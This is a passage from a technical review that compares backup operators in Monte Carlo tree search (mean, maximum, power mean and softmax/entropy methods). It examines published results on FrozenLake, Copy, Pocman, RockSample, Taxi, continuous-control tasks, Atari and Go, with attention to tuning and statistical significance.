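where σ(a) is the estimated standard deviation of its returns and n(a) the number of tries. The weight w(a) is its Boltzmann probability, which is also the derivative of log-sum-exp with respect to Q(a). The formula approximates how much one more try would reduce the variance of the log-sum-exp value. In the example, the noisy action scores more than 200 times as high as either of the others, so the search tries it next.

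## Tree-search experiments that compare the operators

A clean test of a backup operator would keep the search policy, the number of simulations and the tuning effort the same, and change only the rule that combines the action values. Comparisons of Power-UCT with UCT come close to this, because the two algorithms differ only in that rule. MENTS and related planners also change the search policy, so either change could explain a difference in their scores.

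### FrozenLake: softmax early, power mean late

In 2020, Dam and colleagues compared four planners on FrozenLake, an 8 × 8 grid of ice with holes in it. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. It moves in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side. The table gives the share of 500 runs that reached the goal, by the number of simulations before each move:

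| Simulations | Mean (UCT) | Power mean, p = 2.2 | Maximum | MENTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 16,384 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| 65,536 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| 262,144 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

MENTS is far ahead of the power mean at 4,096 simulations. Interpolating between the power mean's first two scores suggests that it would need about three times as many simulations to match that MENTS score. The two are level at 65,536 simulations, and the power mean leads by 0.07 at 262,144. With 500 runs, each success rate has a margin of error of at most about 0.05, and the 0.07 lead is about 2.7 standard errors.

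An experiment by Painter and colleagues on an 8 × 12 version of the lake without slipping suggests why MENTS starts well. In UCT, every estimated value is zero until a simulation reaches the goal, so these values can't guide the search. In MENTS, falling into a hole ends the episode and loses all later entropy bonuses, so the planner avoids holes even before it finds the goal.

The same bonuses may limit MENTS at larger budgets, since more simulations don't remove the distortion they cause. From 65,536 to 262,144 simulations, MENTS gained 0.12 and the power mean gained 0.19. A lower temperature at the largest budget might have narrowed the gap.

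The maximum clearly beat the mean at 16,384 simulations, but the two scored the same at 262,144. Even then, nodes several moves ahead have few visits, and slipping makes their estimates noisy, so the maximum probably still overestimates their values.

### Many actions: the Copy task

In the Copy task, the agent reads a band of 40 characters and writes them onto another band. It earns 1 for each correct character, and a wrong one ends the task. A larger alphabet means more actions. The planner searches only once, at the start, and then follows the resulting tree, so the last characters depend on deep nodes with few visits. These are average scores over 100 runs:

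| Actions | Simulations | Mean (UCT) | Power mean, p = 3 | Maximum | MENTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 144 | 2,048 | 9.00 | 12.35 | 9.55 | 11.96 |
| 144 | 8,192 | 34.66 | 40.00 | 37.52 | 39.37 |
| 144 | 32,768 | 40.00 | 40.00 | 39.77 | 39.35 |
| 200 | 2,048 | 6.43 | 9.11 | 6.99 | 8.86 |
| 200 | 8,192 | 24.50 | 36.02 | 27.89 | 34.63 |
| 200 | 32,768 | 40.00 | 40.00 | 39.93 | 39.42 |

The power mean and MENTS both learn much faster than UCT. At 2,048 simulations, where no planner is near the highest possible score, the power mean's lead over UCT is about 40% with either 144 or 200 actions. At 8,192 simulations, it copies 5.3 more characters than UCT with 144 actions and 11.5 more with 200. It reaches the highest possible score with 144 actions, so the difference between these two leads doesn't show that its advantage grows with the number of actions.

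Dam and colleagues point out that MENTS and the maximum never solve the task reliably. The averages and spreads for these two operators at 32,768 simulations are consistent with every run copying either 39 or 40 characters. If so, MENTS missed one character in 65 of the 100 runs with 144 actions and in 58 with 200 actions. The maximum missed one character in 23 and 7 runs, respectively. These failures are small, but UCT and the power mean had none.

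### Partly hidden states

Two further problems hide part of the state from the agent. In RockSample, a robot on Mars senses which rocks are valuable, collects samples and leaves the map. The three versions have 16, 20 and 40 actions. Dam and colleagues found that Power-UCT beat POMCP, the equivalent of UCT for problems with hidden state, at almost every order p they tried, and that it clearly beat MENTS on the smallest version. They suggest that MENTS may not explore enough there, but say that this needs more analysis. Alternatively, the entropy bonus may make MENTS less likely to leave the map, since leaving ends the bonuses.

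The other problem is Pocman, the maze game with food pellets and ghosts. The table gives average discounted rewards:

| Simulations | Mean (POMCP) | p = 10 | p = 30 | Maximum | MENTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 30.9 | 29.1 | 28.8 | 14.8 | 54.1 |
| 4,096 | 33.5 | 35.3 | 33.9 | 14.9 | 55.4 |
| 16,384 | 33.4 | 44.1 | 42.5 | 14.3 | 53.9 |
| 65,536 | 32.4 | 53.3 | 49.7 | 15.0 | 51.0 |

Increasing the number of simulations from 1,024 to 65,536 does not improve the scores of the mean or the maximum. The power mean at p = 10 starts level with the mean and gains 24 points over the same range. MENTS matches the power mean's final score with only 1,024 simulations and does not improve with more. Avoiding ghosts preserves future entropy bonuses, so the mechanism that helps MENTS in FrozenLake may also help it here.

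The 2022 paper by Dam and colleagues repeats these results and states that Power-UCT outperforms MENTS at 65,536 simulations. The difference is 2.3 points, but the standard error of MENTS's score alone is 3.4, so the data fit a tie equally well. The standard error is this large because the score comes from 100 runs instead of 1,000.

Pocman is also the clearest case in which a high finite order behaves differently from the maximum. At p = 30, a state's value is at least 93% of the value of any action with 10% of the visits, and at least 86% for an action with 1%. The maximum uses an action's full value after a single visit. The power mean's slightly weaker response to rarely visited actions seems to explain why it scores 50 points and the maximum scores 15.

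### The power mean with a polynomial bonus

The 2024 experiments by Dam and colleagues allow a closer comparison. Stochastic-Power-UCT at p = 1 is a mean backup with the polynomial exploration bonus, so comparing it with p = 2 changes the backup but not the form of the bonus. The FrozenLake scores are average discounted rewards over 1,000 runs:

| Grid | Simulations | UCT | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 2.2 |
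|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 2,048 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 4 × 4 | 8,192 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 4 × 4 | 32,768 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 4 × 4 | 131,072 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 4 × 4 | 262,144 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 8 × 8 | 8,192 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 8 × 8 | 32,768 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 8 × 8 | 131,072 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

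On the small grid, p = 2 does about as well as p = 1 with twice as many simulations, until the scores level off. From 65,536 simulations onwards, the two settings differ little or not at all. On the larger grid, scores are still rising at 131,072 simulations, and p = 2 still leads by 0.04. The number of simulations at which the power mean stops helping therefore depends on the size of the problem.

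These scores can't be compared with those from 2020, because the 2020 scores are success rates, these are discounted rewards, and the exploration settings differ. On the 8 × 8 grid with 65,536 simulations, UCT scored 0.54 in 2020 and 0.22 in 2024. With γ = 0.99, reaching the goal after 80 steps gives a discounted reward of only 0.45.

A second test used Taxi, a grid in which the agent must collect three passengers and take them to a destination. With p = 2, the score was worse than UCT's at 512 and 1,024 simulations but better at 16,384 (2.94 against 1.66). Each score comes from only 20 runs, and the results are erratic. The score for p = 1 rose to 2.22 at 2,048 simulations and fell to 1.52 at 8,192. At 16,384, the ranges for p = 1 (1.96 ± 1.04) and p = 2 (2.94 ± 0.95) overlap widely.

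The third test used randomly generated trees with one to four levels and up to 16 actions per node. An action led to the intended node 80% of the time, and the evaluations at the leaves had a standard deviation of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Among orders from 1 to 16, p = 2 gave the most accurate root values. The test did not measure the quality of the decisions.

### Where the power mean adds little

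Stochastic-Power-HOOT, the planner for continuous actions that Dam introduced in 2025, gives the weakest support for the power mean. Its closest rival is POLY-HOOT, which also divides the range of actions into regions and has a polynomial bonus, but backs up the mean. HOOT is an older version with a logarithmic bonus. Dam added noise to the actions, the movements and the observations in all seven tasks. The last column gives p = 2 for the first five tasks and the best order tried for the two robots:

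| Task | HOOT | POLY-HOOT (p = 1) | Stochastic-Power-HOOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 77.85 | 77.85 | 77.85 |
| CartPole, stronger gravity | 38.51 | 77.85 | 77.85 |
| Acrobot | 70.05 | 77.85 | 77.85 |
| Pendulum | 1,043 | 1,206 | 1,397 |
| MountainCar | −0.007 | −0.055 | 27.285 |
| Humanoid robot | −57.35 | −44.40 | −44.12 |
| Hopper robot | 10,453 | 13,231 | 13,348 |

The score of 77.85 is the discounted value of earning 1 on each of 150 steps with γ = 0.99, so it is probably the highest possible. The first three tasks therefore can't show whether p = 1 or p = 2 is better. POLY-HOOT has the same score as the new planner on CartPole with stronger gravity, although Dam writes that only the new planner solves that task.

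On the two robots, the gains over p = 1 are tiny compared with the margins, which are ± 6,110 for the new planner on Hopper and ± 2,844 for POLY-HOOT. The scores therefore don't support Dam's conclusion that Hopper requires a high order, p = 8.

A sensitivity test on CartPole with stronger gravity tried every integer power-mean order p from 1 to 10. Scores ranged from 75.75 to 77.85, with no clear trend. Dam rightly interprets this as robustness to the choice of p, but it also means that on this task the ordinary mean (p = 1) works almost as well as any other order tested.

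MountainCar is the exception. A car in a valley has to build up momentum to reach a distant reward, and only Stochastic-Power-HOOT reached it. Dam credits the polynomial bonus, but POLY-HOOT also has one and failed, so the power mean is a likelier explanation. If 1% of a state's visits go to an action worth 1 and the rest to actions worth 0, the mean backs up a value of 0.01, while the power mean at p = 2 backs up 0.1. The rare success is then more likely to attract further simulations. In Pendulum the lead is 191 points, and the margins just overlap.

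The most recent algorithm, GS-Power-UCT, shares estimates between routes to the same state. *Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT* reports that the algorithm needs fewer simulations than earlier tree and graph planners. The algorithm also uses a polynomial bonus and the power mean, so this result doesn't show how much the power mean contributes.

### Softmax planners on random trees and Atari games

Dam and colleagues (2022) compared UCT with three softmax planners, MENTS, RENTS and TENTS, on random trees and Atari games. Neither test included Power-UCT, so the results don't show whether softmax or power mean backups work better.

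The random trees had up to 16 actions per node and five levels, and all the planners used τ = 0.1 and an exploration coefficient of 0.1. The leaf evaluations had a standard deviation of 0.05, a tenth of the noise in the 2024 trees. TENTS estimated the root value best, but UCT was the least prone to high regret during the search. UCT's advantage matters little in a simulator, where only the final decision counts.

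Another test on these trees used entropy penalties beyond the one in TENTS. Sharper policies brought the root value closer to the optimum, as the theory predicts. No single penalty had the lowest regret in every tree.

For the 22 Atari games, each planner ran 512 simulations per move and started from the action values of a pretrained neural network. The baseline was PUCT, the version of UCT in AlphaGo and its successors. The table gives average scores over 100 runs for six of the games:

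| Game | PUCT, mean | PUCT, maximum | MENTS | RENTS | TENTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 873 | 900 | 1,415 | 1,486 | 1,642 |
| Breakout | 303 | 296 | 309 | 300 | 317 |
| Frostbite | 1,244 | 1,332 | 2,388 | 2,370 | 2,261 |
| Phoenix | 2,747 | 2,627 | 3,098 | 2,582 | 3,975 |
| Seaquest | 3,276 | 3,217 | 3,312 | 3,345 | 3,324 |
| Wizard of Wor | 685 | 666 | 1,211 | 1,241 | 1,231 |

In Dam and colleagues' table, TENTS is not significantly below the best planner in any of the 22 games. The same is true of MENTS in 17 games and RENTS in 16. RENTS has the highest average score in ten games, TENTS in seven and MENTS in five, although Dam and colleagues write that TENTS achieves the highest score in all 22.

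The two PUCT columns are the only pair that differ in the backup alone. The maximum has the higher average in 11 of the 22 games, and the mean in the other 11. Switching between these two extremes seems to make little difference at 512 simulations, so the large gains of the softmax planners in games such as Frostbite probably come mainly from how they choose actions. Dam and colleagues also tuned the temperature separately for each softmax planner and each game but report a single exploration constant, 0.1, for PUCT, which may explain part of the gain.

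### Tests of Boltzmann search on grids and in Go

Painter and colleagues at Oxford tested the same softmax planners alongside their own BTS and DENTS. Their work is a useful check because Dam was not involved, although they did not test the power mean.

On FrozenLake without slipping, DENTS did about as well as MENTS, and BTS kept improving for longer than UCT. The other grid problem was Sailing, in which a boat crosses a 6 × 6 grid in changing wind and every move carries a penalty. UCT did well there, BTS and DENTS kept up with it, and the entropy bonus seemed to hinder MENTS and TENTS slightly. RENTS tended to pick a direction and stick with it, however large the penalty. The penalties give UCT useful information from the first simulation, so the bonus helps less than on FrozenLake. Each planner had 25 runs per problem, with settings from a parameter search.

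In Go, every pair of planners played 100 games with five seconds per move. These are the totals over each planner's 500 games:

| Planner | Games won | Simulations per move |
|---|---|---|
| BTS | 324 | 5,375 |
| DENTS | 323 | 4,677 |
| PUCT | 296 | 1,054 |
| RENTS | 256 | 3,672 |
| MENTS | 196 | 4,851 |
| TENTS | 105 | 5,206 |

All the planners in this tournament backed up average returns, so the results compare search policies. TENTS did best on the random trees but came last in Go, where it lacked the backup that had kept its values close to the optimum. Its poor result is evidence against its way of choosing moves, at least when a network's predictions guide the search.

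BTS and DENTS each beat PUCT by about 58 games to 42. Two equally strong players would produce a result at least this uneven about 13% of the time, so neither match is conclusive. BTS and DENTS also ran four to five times as many simulations as PUCT in the same time, because they can draw moves from a stored table of probabilities instead of recalculating a score for every move. Their advantage might disappear with equal numbers of simulations. Li and Lim's Go matches with Softmax MCTS tested the backup more directly, and both of their tuned schedules beat the mean backup.

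Most other comparisons in this section count simulations and ignore computing time, which also depends on the backup. A planner can update the mean with one addition. It can update the power mean almost as quickly by storing the sum of n(a) Q(a)ᵖ and replacing only the term that changed. The maximum requires a sorted structure or a pass over all actions. Painter and colleagues found a fast update for log-sum-exp numerically unstable, so they had to recalculate the whole sum at each node in MENTS.

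### Tuning, run counts and replication

In the 2020 experiments, Dam and colleagues tuned p for Power-UCT and two parameters for MENTS. They tuned UCT's exploration constant in FrozenLake but took it from earlier work in RockSample, so in RockSample tuning could improve Power-UCT through p but could not improve UCT.

The optimizer's curse also inflates the score of the best setting. Suppose five values of p all have a true success rate of 0.69 in FrozenLake. Measuring each over 500 runs and reporting the best result would overstate the success rate by about 0.024 on average. This bias is too small to explain the power mean's lead of 0.12 over UCT, but it is a third of its lead over MENTS. In Taxi, where the margins suggest a standard error of about 0.5, the same procedure would add about 0.6, which is more than half of the lead that p = 2 has over p = 1.

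In 2024, Dam and colleagues tuned the exploration constant separately for each planner, which is fairer. But the largest value they tried in FrozenLake and Taxi was 1.5, and several planners did best at that value, including UCT on the 8 × 8 grid and in Taxi, and p = 1 on the 4 × 4 grid and in Taxi. These planners might have done even better with a larger constant. The planner with p = 2 did best at 1.5 only in Taxi, so the limited range may have hurt the mean's results more than the power mean's.

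All the power-mean results here come from Tuan Dam and various co-authors. Their planners share much of their design, and they repeatedly test on FrozenLake, so agreement between these papers is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be. The softmax planners have had a more independent test in Go, where TENTS looked worst, although it had looked best in the tests by Dam and colleagues.

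### Patterns by regime

The number of simulations has the clearest effect. With few simulations and rare rewards, MENTS performs best because its bonus guides the search before any reward has been found. With more simulations, the power mean catches up with MENTS in Pocman and overtakes it in FrozenLake. Once a small problem is nearly solved, as in the 4 × 4 FrozenLake, the mean does equally well. When rewards are frequent, as in Sailing, MENTS loses much of its early advantage.

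The effect of noise is harder to isolate, because none of these experiments varied only the noise. The maximum did worst where outcomes were uncertain and mistakes were heavily penalised, as in Pocman, and where a neural network's evaluations were noisy, as in Go. Moderate values of p, from 2 to 3, worked in FrozenLake, Copy and the noisy random trees. In Pocman, p = 10 worked best, perhaps because the rewards were rescaled. The best p for one problem is therefore a poor guide to the best p for another.

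In the Copy task, the power mean can save many simulations when there are 144 or 200 actions, but the results don't show that its relative advantage keeps growing with the number of actions. The power mean made no measurable difference for the humanoid robot, which has a 17-dimensional action space, and made the largest difference of all in MountainCar, which has a simple one. In these tests, the rarity of success predicts the benefit of the power mean better than the number of actions does.
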